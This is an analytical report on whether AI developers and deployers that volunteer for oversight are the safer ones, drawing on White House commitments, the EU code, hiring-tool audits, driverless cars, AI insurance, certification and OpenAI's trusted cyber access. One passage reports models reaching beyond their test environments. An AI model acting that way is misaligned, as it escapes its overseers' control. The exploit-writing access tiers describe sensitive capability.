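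Strict entry rules can stop poor performers from benefiting, but they also change what everyone else gains by joining. Suppose a seal costs each of the five deployers 12 a year. It brings in business worth 8, plus 3 for each point of a deployer's risk, because riskier deployers have more distrust to overcome. Without checks, deployers 2 to 5 gain by joining and deployer 1 loses 1. If the certifier starts testing applicants, and passing costs them 6 for each point of risk, nobody joins at first, since even deployer 1 would lose 7. But if customers come to trust the seal and its basic value rises from 8 to 20, deployers 1 and 2 gain 5 and 2, while the others stay out.

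BBBOnLine may have been partway through this process. It required applicants to join their local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and follow about three dozen privacy rules. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. Three of BBBOnLine's 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with the 15 or 16 expected at TRUSTe's rate. The evidence that BBBOnLine's sites were more trustworthy than uncertified sites is weaker, because the difference wasn't statistically significant and, among complex sites, the estimate favored the uncertified ones.

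The stricter seal, BBBOnLine, never became widespread. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and eventually closed its privacy programme to new applicants. Edelman doubts that its approach could work for a much larger number of sites. A careful scheme for AI deployers might likewise end up with trustworthy members but leave a huge number of other deployers unmonitored.

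Who pays the certifier also matters, though less clearly. TRUSTe charged its members up to $7,999 a year, so it lost a fee whenever it turned a site away. But BBBOnLine charged up to $7,000 and still had better members, and companies pay for their own financial audits too. A certifier paid by the companies it checks has a reason to be lenient, but other pressures may outweigh it. Edelman proposes making certifiers liable for negligent approvals, an approach that has been tried with auditing firms, with mixed results. Comparing whole schemes is a crude way to isolate the effect of payment, and a field experiment that changed how auditors were paid offers a better test.

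Neither of the schemes with bad members did much to remove them. TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Responsible Care had expelled nobody. King and Lenox contrast it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators set up to oversee themselves. The Institute twice passed its assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case, so its members knew that a bad report could have consequences.

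King similarly writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often on third-party checks. Later results from Responsible Care suggest that third-party checks may achieve little by themselves. The Audit Policy included outside pressure because the EPA could still inspect and punish firms that stayed silent.

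Unlike an individual driver, an organisation may run several operations that differ in how safe they are. A chemical firm joined Responsible Care as a whole, although some of its plants were much dirtier than others. A bank might similarly join a monitoring programme because its customer-service agent works well, while also running a riskier agent that approves loans. The programme will cover the loan agent too if membership applies to every system the bank uses, but if the bank can choose which systems to enrol, it can leave the loan agent out.

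## Which AI companies have volunteered or disclosed, and were they the safer ones?

There is less evidence about who volunteers in AI than about which drivers or chemical firms do, and most of it concerns developers. The largest developers have signed several sets of voluntary safety commitments since 2023. The first to sign tended to publish more about their safety practices, but that doesn't show that their systems cause less harm. Among deployers, the most useful cases are New York employers that use automated hiring tools and companies that run driverless cars.

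### Sixteen developers and the same eight promises

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people probe their models for dangerous behaviour (known as red-teaming), to report publicly on what the models can and cannot do, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run a copy of the model. The White House created no mechanism for checking whether the companies kept these commitments.

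Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from the outside whether companies had kept their commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

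The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3% (4 points), although it had had the least time to act on its promises. All 16 companies had made essentially the same promises. Someone who knew only that a company had signed, and guessed the average score, would have been 30 percentage points too low for OpenAI and 40 too high for Apple.

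Some of the lowest scores were for protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, but their detailed results average 22.9% because they include three points for Palantir. The commitment had three questions, so the companies could earn 48 points in total. Without Palantir's points, five companies earned 8 points between them, which gives the 17%. With them, the total is 11 points, and ten companies are at zero. Either way, most of the signatories had published nothing that satisfied the researchers.

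All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which helps sell the models, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations. Eight scored zero for rewarding outsiders who find flaws in their AI systems. Those zeros are harder to excuse than silence about security, because a reward works only if people know about it.

### Why a disclosure score is not a safety score

In this study, a zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company may have good reason to keep its defences against theft secret. If two developers protected their model weights equally well but only one described its precautions in a blog post, that developer could score 100% on weight security while the other would score 0%.

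A company first decides whether to sign a commitment and then decides what to disclose about keeping it, so disclosure adds a second selection effect. Grossman's and Milgrom's argument that silence is bad news is weak here, because companies often have innocent reasons for staying silent.

The scoring was sometimes generous as well as harsh. Eight of the 16 companies made no audio or image models, but each got all four points for the commitment to label AI-generated sounds and pictures. Apple's entire score was four points. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though, as Wang and colleagues note, encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

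The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the scoring, so the extra two months are unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. That would be a selection effect, with companies that were already closer to meeting the commitments signing sooner.

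However, the kind of company may matter more than the timing. Six of the seven early signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, and the six averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the average of the companies that signed in September. One company can't settle the question, but Inflection's score doesn't support the idea that signing early is itself a good sign. The Forum also publishes technical advice on carrying out such commitments, so membership may have raised scores.

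None of this shows whether signing changed anything. Wang and colleagues did not score companies that had refused to sign, or the signatories before 2023, so the study has neither a non-members' rate nor an estimate of *m*, the rate that members would have had without the programme. To fill part of this gap, they recommend that companies report after six months on what they did for each commitment and clarify what they would have done anyway.

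### The White House accord of 2026

Six companies made a new set of voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026, when their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

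1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

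The accord is more specific than most of the 2023 commitments and adds an outside check that they lacked. But it creates no legal requirements, and none of its four layers obliges a company to publish its auditor's findings. Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

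The signatories also gave up little by joining. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that several of the practices were already in place at all six companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) likewise reports that companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to. In the five-bank model's terms, the burden of joining, *K*, was low. A low burden makes joining easy for careful and less careful companies alike, so a signature reveals little about how careful a company is.

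Microsoft and Amazon are the most notable companies that did not sign the accord, though Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the other companies agreed to it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had proposed the accord and circulated the draft, according to accounts collected in The Next Web's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026).

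Zuckerberg's role is surprising because Meta had been reluctant to accept a different kind of oversight. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system that gives the federal government access to certain advanced models before release, according to the legal commentary site Mondaq. Later that month, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to submit its models for federal review, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two positions may be consistent, because under the accord a company hires its own auditor, which may be easier to accept than a government inspection.

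The accord originally had no deadlines, but the six companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The board review is a weaker commitment, since the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

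The accord still has no penalty for missing a deadline and no date by which the auditors must finish their work, so it is too early to judge whether it has changed anything. Hiring an auditor on time will show only that a company can keep the easiest part of the promise.

The signatories' known safety failures are also weak evidence of whether they were the safer companies. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments, and Infosecurity Magazine links the accord's wording on unintended access to these disclosures. Anthropic and OpenAI also had the two highest scores for their 2023 commitments. But developers that look for incidents and publish them will have more known incidents than those that don't, as with banks that start keeping logs, so this overlap isn't good evidence that the companies that volunteer most are the most dangerous.

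### Different schemes attract different developers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary in a narrower sense, because the AI Act already imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. The code gives them one way to show that they comply, and a developer that refuses to sign must meet the same duties in some other way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

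By September 2026, 21 organisations had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and Nvidia were not on the list. An encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, calls Meta the most notable company to have declined, and adds that China's Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed.

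| Developer | Score on 2023 commitments | EU code | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | 80% | Signed | Signed |
| Google | 77% | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | 73% | Signed | Not signed |
| Amazon | 67% | Signed | Not signed |
| Meta | 67% | Not signed | Signed |
| Nvidia | 50% | Not signed | Signed |
| xAI | Did not join | Safety chapter only | Signed |

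Microsoft and Amazon accepted the European code but not the American accord, while Meta and Nvidia did the opposite, so a general willingness to volunteer does not explain the pattern. A regulator that treated one signature as evidence of a company's overall attitude to oversight would misjudge half of the developers in the table.

In a rough test using the 2023 scores, companies that already disclosed more were more likely to sign the later European code. Of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored, the seven that later signed the full code had averaged 68%, while the other nine had averaged 42%. The code can't have caused this difference, because the scores cover documents published up to the end of 2024 and the code appeared in July 2025.

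That gap is less impressive than it looks, because some of the 16 companies largely don't develop models and had little reason to sign a code for model developers. Among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, only Meta didn't sign, and it scored the same as Amazon. There is hardly any gap for the accord, where the five signatories with a 2023 score had averaged 71%, compared with 70% for Microsoft and Amazon. All of these comparisons measure how much developers disclosed, and they involve very few companies.

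Membership of the code can also shrink. The European Commission's list had 28 names in April 2026. By September, it had lost eight small organisations and gained one. As with the drivers who dropped out of monitoring, such departures can make the remaining members look better than the original group.

Regulators can still act against developers that stay out of the code. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers that stay out are therefore a smaller worry under the European code than under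 the accord, which isn't backed by such powers.

### Employers that decide whether the law covers them

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that deploy automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, these employers have had to get the tool independently audited for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell job applicants about the tool. Although the law is compulsory, in practice it resembles a voluntary programme because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

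The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other factors. If a company's software scores every applicant out of 100 and a recruiter reads the scores alongside the CVs, the company can conclude that the score is just one factor among several and that no audit is needed. It doesn't have to explain this conclusion to the city or anyone else.

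In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

The researchers did not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law. An employer with no published audit might not use a hiring tool, or might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition. It might also have ignored the law, or posted its audit where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell from a missing audit whether an employer is complying. A list of employers that use hiring tools would have made the 18 audits much easier to interpret, but no such list existed.

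Nearly all the impact ratios in the audits that employers did publish were above 0.8. An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 40/50, or 0.8. American employment regulators have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb, treating a lower ratio as a possible sign of discrimination.

This is what advantageous selection would produce. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 could give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, while the city's fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, though they can accumulate daily. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may help explain the good results. Most hiring tools may also pass this test, or some employers may have fixed or abandoned a biased tool before publishing. The published audits don't contain enough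 information to tell these explanations apart.

Published audits could all show passes even if many hiring tools fail. Suppose 100 employers each use a hiring tool, and 60 of the tools pass with ratios above 0.8 while 40 fail with ratios below it. If 10 employers with passing tools publish their audits and none with failing tools do, every public audit shows a pass. The 90 employers that don't publish have 50 tools that pass and 40 that fail. Their failure rate is 44%, compared with 40% for all employers, and that difference is too small to start unravelling.

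Later official findings suggest that employers risked little by staying silent. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints, and it had received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% didn't reach the right place.

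Few complaints don't necessarily mean few violations, because rejected applicants usually can't tell whether software played a part, and the employer that would have to notify them also decides whether the law applies. The department itself reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. Those violations were not proven, but the difference shows how much the apparent safety of companies that disclose nothing can depend on how closely they are examined.

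Local Law 144 is still weak evidence about who would join a truly voluntary programme. Some of the 18 employers may have published because their lawyers read the definition cautiously, and others because they hire so many people in New York that they expected attention. Nobody has compared employers that published with those that didn't on how fairly they treat applicants. That would require data from the second group's tools, which the law failed to make public.

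### Driverless cars: counting crashes without miles

Driverless car companies ought to be a better test, because federal regulators ask them for both a voluntary disclosure and a compulsory one. Many of them are developers as well as deployers, since they build the driving system and operate the cars.

The voluntary disclosure is a safety self-assessment. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, introduced the current version in its 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*. The guidance lists 12 topics that a company might cover, such as how its cars detect objects, what they do when something fails, and how the company protects them from hackers. NHTSA doesn't approve the assessments. Waymo, Zoox and General Motors were among the companies that published one.

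Since June 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use during the 30 seconds before impact. These reports should reveal more than the self-assessments, because companies can't legally leave out crashes that meet the reporting criteria.

We can't use the federal crash data alone to compare crashes per million miles between companies that published a self-assessment and those that did not, because the data include the number of crashes but not the number of miles. NHTSA warns that the counts don't account for how many vehicles a company operates or how far they travel.

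Accounting for the missing mileage could easily reverse the result. Suppose a company that published a self-assessment has 30 crashes in 10 million miles, while one that didn't has 6 crashes in 1 million. The first company has five times as many crashes but half the crash rate, at 3 per million miles instead of 6. An observer with only the crash counts would conclude that the disclosing company was more dangerous.

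Other sources of mileage only partly solve the problem. California has required companies that test automated vehicles on its roads to report their test miles, but the federal crash data cover every state and include commercial service, so dividing national crashes by Californian test miles would give a meaningless rate. Even with the right miles, a company whose cars drive slowly through crowded city centres would have different crashes from one whose lorries use motorways. In 2025 NHTSA also stopped requiring companies to report some minor crashes, which makes it harder to compare earlier years with later ones.

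Waymo publishes its own mileage. In a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found substantially fewer injury crashes than they estimated for human drivers. This is good evidence about Waymo's cars, but it doesn't show that companies that disclose are safer than companies that don't. A company with a worse record than human drivers would have less reason to publish the comparison, and Waymo's data doesn't cover the rest of the industry's miles.

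The available data therefore can't show whether the companies that volunteered a self-assessment had better safety records. One case does show that publishing a self-assessment doesn't guarantee openness. General Motors published one in 2018 for the cars developed by Cruise, its driverless-car subsidiary. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just struck, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting. Even compulsory disclosure depends on regulators being able to discover what a company has omitted, which was possible in this case because there was video.

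In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a more demanding voluntary programme called AV STEP, the ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (ADS stands for automated driving system). An independent assessor would review each participating company's safety case and safety management, and the company would report regularly to NHTSA about its operations. The agency took public comments until March 2025 and had not issued a final rule by the end of that year.

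The design of AV STEP would affect who joined. The proposal included a new way for participants to get exemptions from federal vehicle standards, some of which assume that a car has a human driver. This would be most useful to a company whose cars have no steering wheel or pedals, and of little use to one that fits its equipment to ordinary cars. Participants might therefore differ from other companies mainly in the kind of vehicle they operate. If they also reported their miles, NHTSA could at least calculate crash rates for them, but not for the companies that stayed out.

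## What do AI deployers gain by accepting monitoring, and who takes the offer?

Like the exemptions proposed for AV STEP, other rewards for accepting monitoring suit some AI deployers better than others. Insurers cover mistakes that older policies may not pay for, certifiers offer a badge that helps to sell an AI agent, and model providers let approved security teams use their models in ways that are blocked for everyone else. The terms of these offers are fairly clear, but there are hardly any figures on who accepts them.

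### Insurance priced by usage data

A bank may already have insurance for its AI agent's mistakes without having asked for it. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent coverage", meaning ordinary policies, such as those for cyberattacks or professional errors, that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers have started to add exclusions for AI, and some now sell policies that cover it explicitly. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 of these products and add-ons. For example, Munich Re emphasises models whose performance declines over time, while Armilla emphasises invented answers. The list relies on insurers' public statements, so it doesn't show what a policy would pay or how many deployers have bought one.

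Trout and colleagues want insurers to base the price of explicit cover partly on how a deployer uses AI, much as telematics insurers base car premiums on how people drive. They expect the market to develop in two stages. At first, an insurer would audit the bank thoroughly, give it time to fix any problems, and then check again. After that, the agent itself would be tested about every quarter, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and there would be a full audit every year. A bank that left problems unfixed would pay more or lose its cover. This would take a lot of work, but insurers would learn which safeguards reduce losses.

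Later, model providers and cloud hosts would pass usage records to the insurer, making monitoring cheap enough for smaller deployers. Complex or high-risk systems would still need audits. The table lists the signals that Trout and colleagues propose and what an insurer could learn from each.

| Signal | What it could tell an insurer about a bank's agent |
|---|---|
| Volume of use, and how often the bank hits the provider's limits | How much work the agent does |
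| Which tools the agent uses, in what order, and how often it moves money or changes records | How much damage a mistake could do |
| Ratio of text going in to text coming out | What kind of system it is |
| Structure of the agent's standing instructions | How tightly the bank has defined its job |
| Model version | Whether the bank has changed or updated the model |
| Whether the content filter is on, and how often the provider blocks requests | Whether a basic safeguard is working |
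| How often the bank replaces its access keys | How careful it is about security |
| Whether requests for human approval appear when they should | Whether staff really oversee the agent |
| Anonymous summary of topics | Whether the agent has drifted from customer support into financial advice |

Most of these signals show how much a bank relies on its agent and whether certain safeguards are in place, but they don't directly show whether the agent's answers are right. They are more like MetroMile's mileage counts than a record of how somebody drives.

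Records of tool use may still help predict risk. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) scored 5,000 recorded runs of coding agents on features such as how hard each action would be to undo. The score ranked a failed run as riskier than one that didn't fail about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the sequences of tool calls reached only 68%. An insurer could use scores like these to adjust its prices, but it would misjudge many deployers.

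Trout and colleagues expect adverse selection by default, because deployers know much more than insurers about how well they manage their agents. Two banks' voice agents for financial advice might look alike on an application form, even though only one bank filters its agent's answers and has staff ready to step in. Charging both banks the same price would overcharge the careful one.

In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, a flat price for each AI product made customers with little at stake overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial deployments received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. These amounts depend on values the researchers assumed, because there are no histories of settled claims for AI agents yet.

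Some of the people behind the telemetry proposal could profit from it. Cristian Trout, the lead author, and two co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents and maintains AIUC-1. Other co-authors work for insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a good reason to check the evidence that insurers reduce losses, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

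### How selection could explain the cyber insurance figures

Trout and colleagues take that evidence from cyber insurance, which covers ordinary firms. They use regulators' data on the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups to compare loss ratios, which are claims and claim-handling costs as a share of premiums. The best quarter of insurers averaged 29% between 2018 and 2024, well below the market as a whole. They attribute this to careful choice of customers, compulsory security measures and advice on preventing losses, but acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers improve security.

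One problem is that the best quarter is defined by its low loss ratios, so luck alone could give it a low average. If 20 insurers had identical customers and methods, and luck scattered their loss ratios around 50% with a standard deviation of 17 points, the best five in any year would average about 29%. Luck is probably not the whole explanation, because Trout and colleagues note that Corvus and Beazley, two specialists known for helping customers prevent losses, report similarly low ratios.

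Selection could produce the same figure without any luck. Suppose insurer A accepts only firms with good backups and secure logins, whose expected claims are $30 for every $100 of premium. Insurer B takes the firms that A rejects, whose expected claims are $80 for every $100. Their loss ratios are 30% and 80%, although neither insurer has changed any firm's security. A loss ratio also depends on price, so an insurer can lower it just by charging more.

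The gap between the best and worst quarters grew from 53 points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. Trout and colleagues find this telling, but a surge that raised everyone's losses by half would have taken A's ratio from 30% to 45% and B's from 80% to 120%. The gap between them would have grown from 50 points to 75 even if A had helped none of its customers resist the attacks.

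The other main evidence comes from Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025), which reports that insured German firms' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Allianz, which sells cyber insurance, attributes the difference partly to its customers' awareness of risk. Its head of cyber insurance for North America, Tresa Stephens, describes advantageous selection when she says that companies that buy cover "tend to be risk aware" and are more willing to invest in security.

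A difference in caution could explain the whole gap if attackers increasingly chose easy targets. For example, 100 firms might each lose €10,000 a year to cybercrime, with 20 careful firms insured and the other 80 uninsured. Four years later, the careful firms lose €17,000 each and the others lose €39,500. Annual losses have risen by 70% among the insured and by 250% in total, from €1 million to €3.5 million. The losses would be the same if the careful firms had never bought insurance.

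Attackers do seem to be moving to companies with weaker protection. Michael Daum, Allianz's head of cyber claims, says this is happening, and that the specialists who help Allianz's customers after attacks are mostly dealing with uninsured and smaller firms. Even if insurance did make its customers harder to attack, some of the harm might move to uninsured firms.

The two percentages may also measure different things. Allianz describes them as insurance industry figures, but it cites a survey of companies by Bitkom, a German technology association. Companies in Bitkom's 2024 survey reported thefts that included patents, according to Insurance Journal (2024). A stolen patent could cost a firm a great deal without leading to an insurance claim.

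Insurance may still cause some of the benefit. Allianz notes that many security measures are a condition of getting cover, and a firm that installs them to qualify is safer because of insurance. A firm that already had them contributes only to the selection effect, as does a firm that the insurer turns away. The German figures don't show how many firms are in each group.

Cyber insurance seems to attract careful firms, but Trout and colleagues expect AI insurance to attract risky ones. Screening could explain the difference, because a bank with an error-prone agent might fail a strict insurer's checks or decide not to apply.

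AI insurers may already have some success at picking careful customers. Nearly half of the underwriters in a survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only a fifth of businesses in a separate Deloitte survey reported mature governance of autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues mainly attribute this gap to overconfident underwriters, but concede that good selection might explain part of it.

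### Certificates for agents and for organisations

A deployer that wants to earn customers' trust can seek a certificate instead of accepting monitoring. ISO 42001 and AIUC-1 both involve outside auditors, but the two audits cover different things.

| | ISO 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | How an organisation manages AI | A particular AI agent and the controls around it |
| Technical tests | Required, with no set pass mark | The agent must reach set scores every quarter |
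| How often the standard changes | Probably about every five years | Every quarter |
| Who approves the auditors | Independent accreditation bodies | AIUC |

A bank could therefore hold ISO 42001 certification while its agent gave many wrong answers, provided the bank had a proper system for managing the problem. AIUC-1 should be a better guide to an agent's behaviour, though it doesn't test everything. Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's requirements on safety and effects on society.

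Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a certificate holder, describes how a company gets certified. The applicant agrees on what the audit will cover, gathers evidence and fills any gaps. Testers then look for invented answers, unsafe tool calls and vulnerability to deliberate attacks, and the applicant deals with what they find. The applicant then receives an audit report, a certificate and a badge to use in its marketing.

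AIUC-1 is aimed at companies that sell AI agents. Certificate holders include Fin, which sells a customer service agent, and Fieldguide (2026), which sells agents that help accountants with audits. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists holders in a public registry. The certificate covers the seller's product, but a bank that buys Fin's agent may connect it to different tools or give it different data. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to check exactly which agent, tools and model version the auditor examined.

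Companies probably seek certificates largely because their customers want them. Zeltser thinks the clearest reason to pursue AIUC-1 is that buyers are asking for it. A company that sells agents to banks will get more of these requests than a hospital that builds an agent for its own staff, regardless of which agent is safer. Legal protection is unlikely to be a strong motive yet, because Trout and colleagues expect that a certificate will almost never settle an American negligence case by itself. Certification therefore lacks the legal protection that attracted the riskier deployers in the five-bank model.

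A company can also leave its riskier agents out of the audit. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides which of its products to submit. The company also chooses the auditor, who may hope for repeat business.

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certificate holders. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, gave inflated ratings to companies that paid them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. This gives AIUC a reason to be strict that TRUSTe lacked, but only with certificate holders that also buy its insurance.

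Nobody appears to have published a comparison of incident rates between holders and non-holders of either certificate. Both certificates are new. AIUC-1 dates from 2025, and ANAB, an American accreditation body, first approved a certifier for ISO 42001 in September 2024, according to the auditing firm Sensiba. That certifier, Schellman, also became the first AIUC-1 auditor.

The certification process produces some of the data needed for such a comparison. If an applicant's agent invented answers in 8% of its first tests and 2% of its last, the 8% would better reflect the kind of deployer that applies. If only the certificate is published, readers can't see how much the agent improved.

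### Wider access for vetted security teams

AI models that find weaknesses in software can help defenders fix them and attackers exploit them, so OpenAI limits what most customers can do with its models. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a programme that relaxes these limits for approved defenders. The table shows how each level of access handled a publicly known software flaw in May 2026.

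| Access | What the model did in OpenAI's examples | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-5.5 | Refused to write a working attack, and offered safer help | None beyond the usual terms |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Wrote a working attack for testing a fix, but declined to run it on a live system | Vetting and a login that resists phishing |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Built a tool for attacking a live system and tried it on a test service | Stronger vetting, approved uses and monitoring for misuse |

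OpenAI continues to block requests for help with stealing passwords or deploying malware, even from approved users. It has since expanded its security work under the name Daybreak. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI added "Blue" and "Red" tiers in August 2026. Shao's (2026) *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November, at first only to a small number of approved customers.

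Little is public about how closely OpenAI watches these users or how many there are. Its May announcement mentions monitoring for misuse, but not what the company records, how long it keeps the records or who can see them. The announcement names Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk among OpenAI's partners, but gives no figures for applications, rejections, members or incidents. OpenAI chose which partners to name, so these well-known technology and security companies may not be typical of its users.

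The reward would appeal most to organisations that do dangerous work. A team that tests a bank's defences by attacking them constantly runs into refusals, while the team behind the bank's customer-service agent may never see one. Members will therefore tend to use AI for riskier tasks than other customers, even though vetting should make them more trustworthy. They resemble the city drivers in the earlier example, who had more accidents than country drivers despite being careful for city drivers. Comparing members' incidents with those of all other customers would reveal little about vetting or monitoring.

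The model's training also complicates the comparison. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within limits that researchers set. If its users had few incidents, that could be because the users were careful, the monitoring worked or the model behaved better.

Price may keep out some defenders who would pass the vetting. *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered $1 billion in credits to cyber defenders in September 2026. If so, the organisations that join because of the credits would be those with small budgets, which aren't necessarily careless and may gain more from the help than large security companies do.

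OpenAI still does some monitoring of customers who stay out of the programme. In its example, the ordinary model flagged a request as a possible security risk and suggested applying for trusted access. Criminals would also value the extra capabilities, but they have good reason to avoid a programme that checks who they are. Only people who use somebody else's model escape OpenAI's monitoring entirely.

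### How far the evidence from drivers carries over

Jin and Vasserman found that safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring when a good score lowered their premium. Deployers that can rely on their agents to score well should often be more likely to accept it too. The effects are much less likely to be similar in size, because deployers face different choices.

Nearly every American state requires drivers to have liability insurance, so drivers who refused the monitoring device still bought a policy, and the insurer could count the claims of those who stayed with it. Deployers generally don't have to insure their AI, so one that dislikes monitoring can go without explicit cover, which leaves AI insurers with no record of its losses. Compulsory insurance would prevent this. Silent coverage makes it easier to go without, because a bank whose ordinary policy might pay for AI losses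 has little reason to share its logs to get another policy. New exclusions will weaken that reason, but the banks that expect losses will be the most eager to replace the cover they have lost.

The insurer also had a huge number of customers, which matters when losses are rare. Suppose serious AI incidents were as common as drivers' liability claims, at 45 per 1,000 deployers every six months, and members had 30% fewer than non-members. A simple comparison would need about 3,200 members and 3,200 non-members to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A new AI scheme could take years to get that many members.

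Many AI deployers may also suffer losses at once. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have over 80% of the market for models that businesses use through an API. A fault in one of those models could affect careful and careless deployers on the same day. Car accidents are mostly separate events, so an insurer can learn more from a thousand of them than from a thousand AI failures with the same cause.

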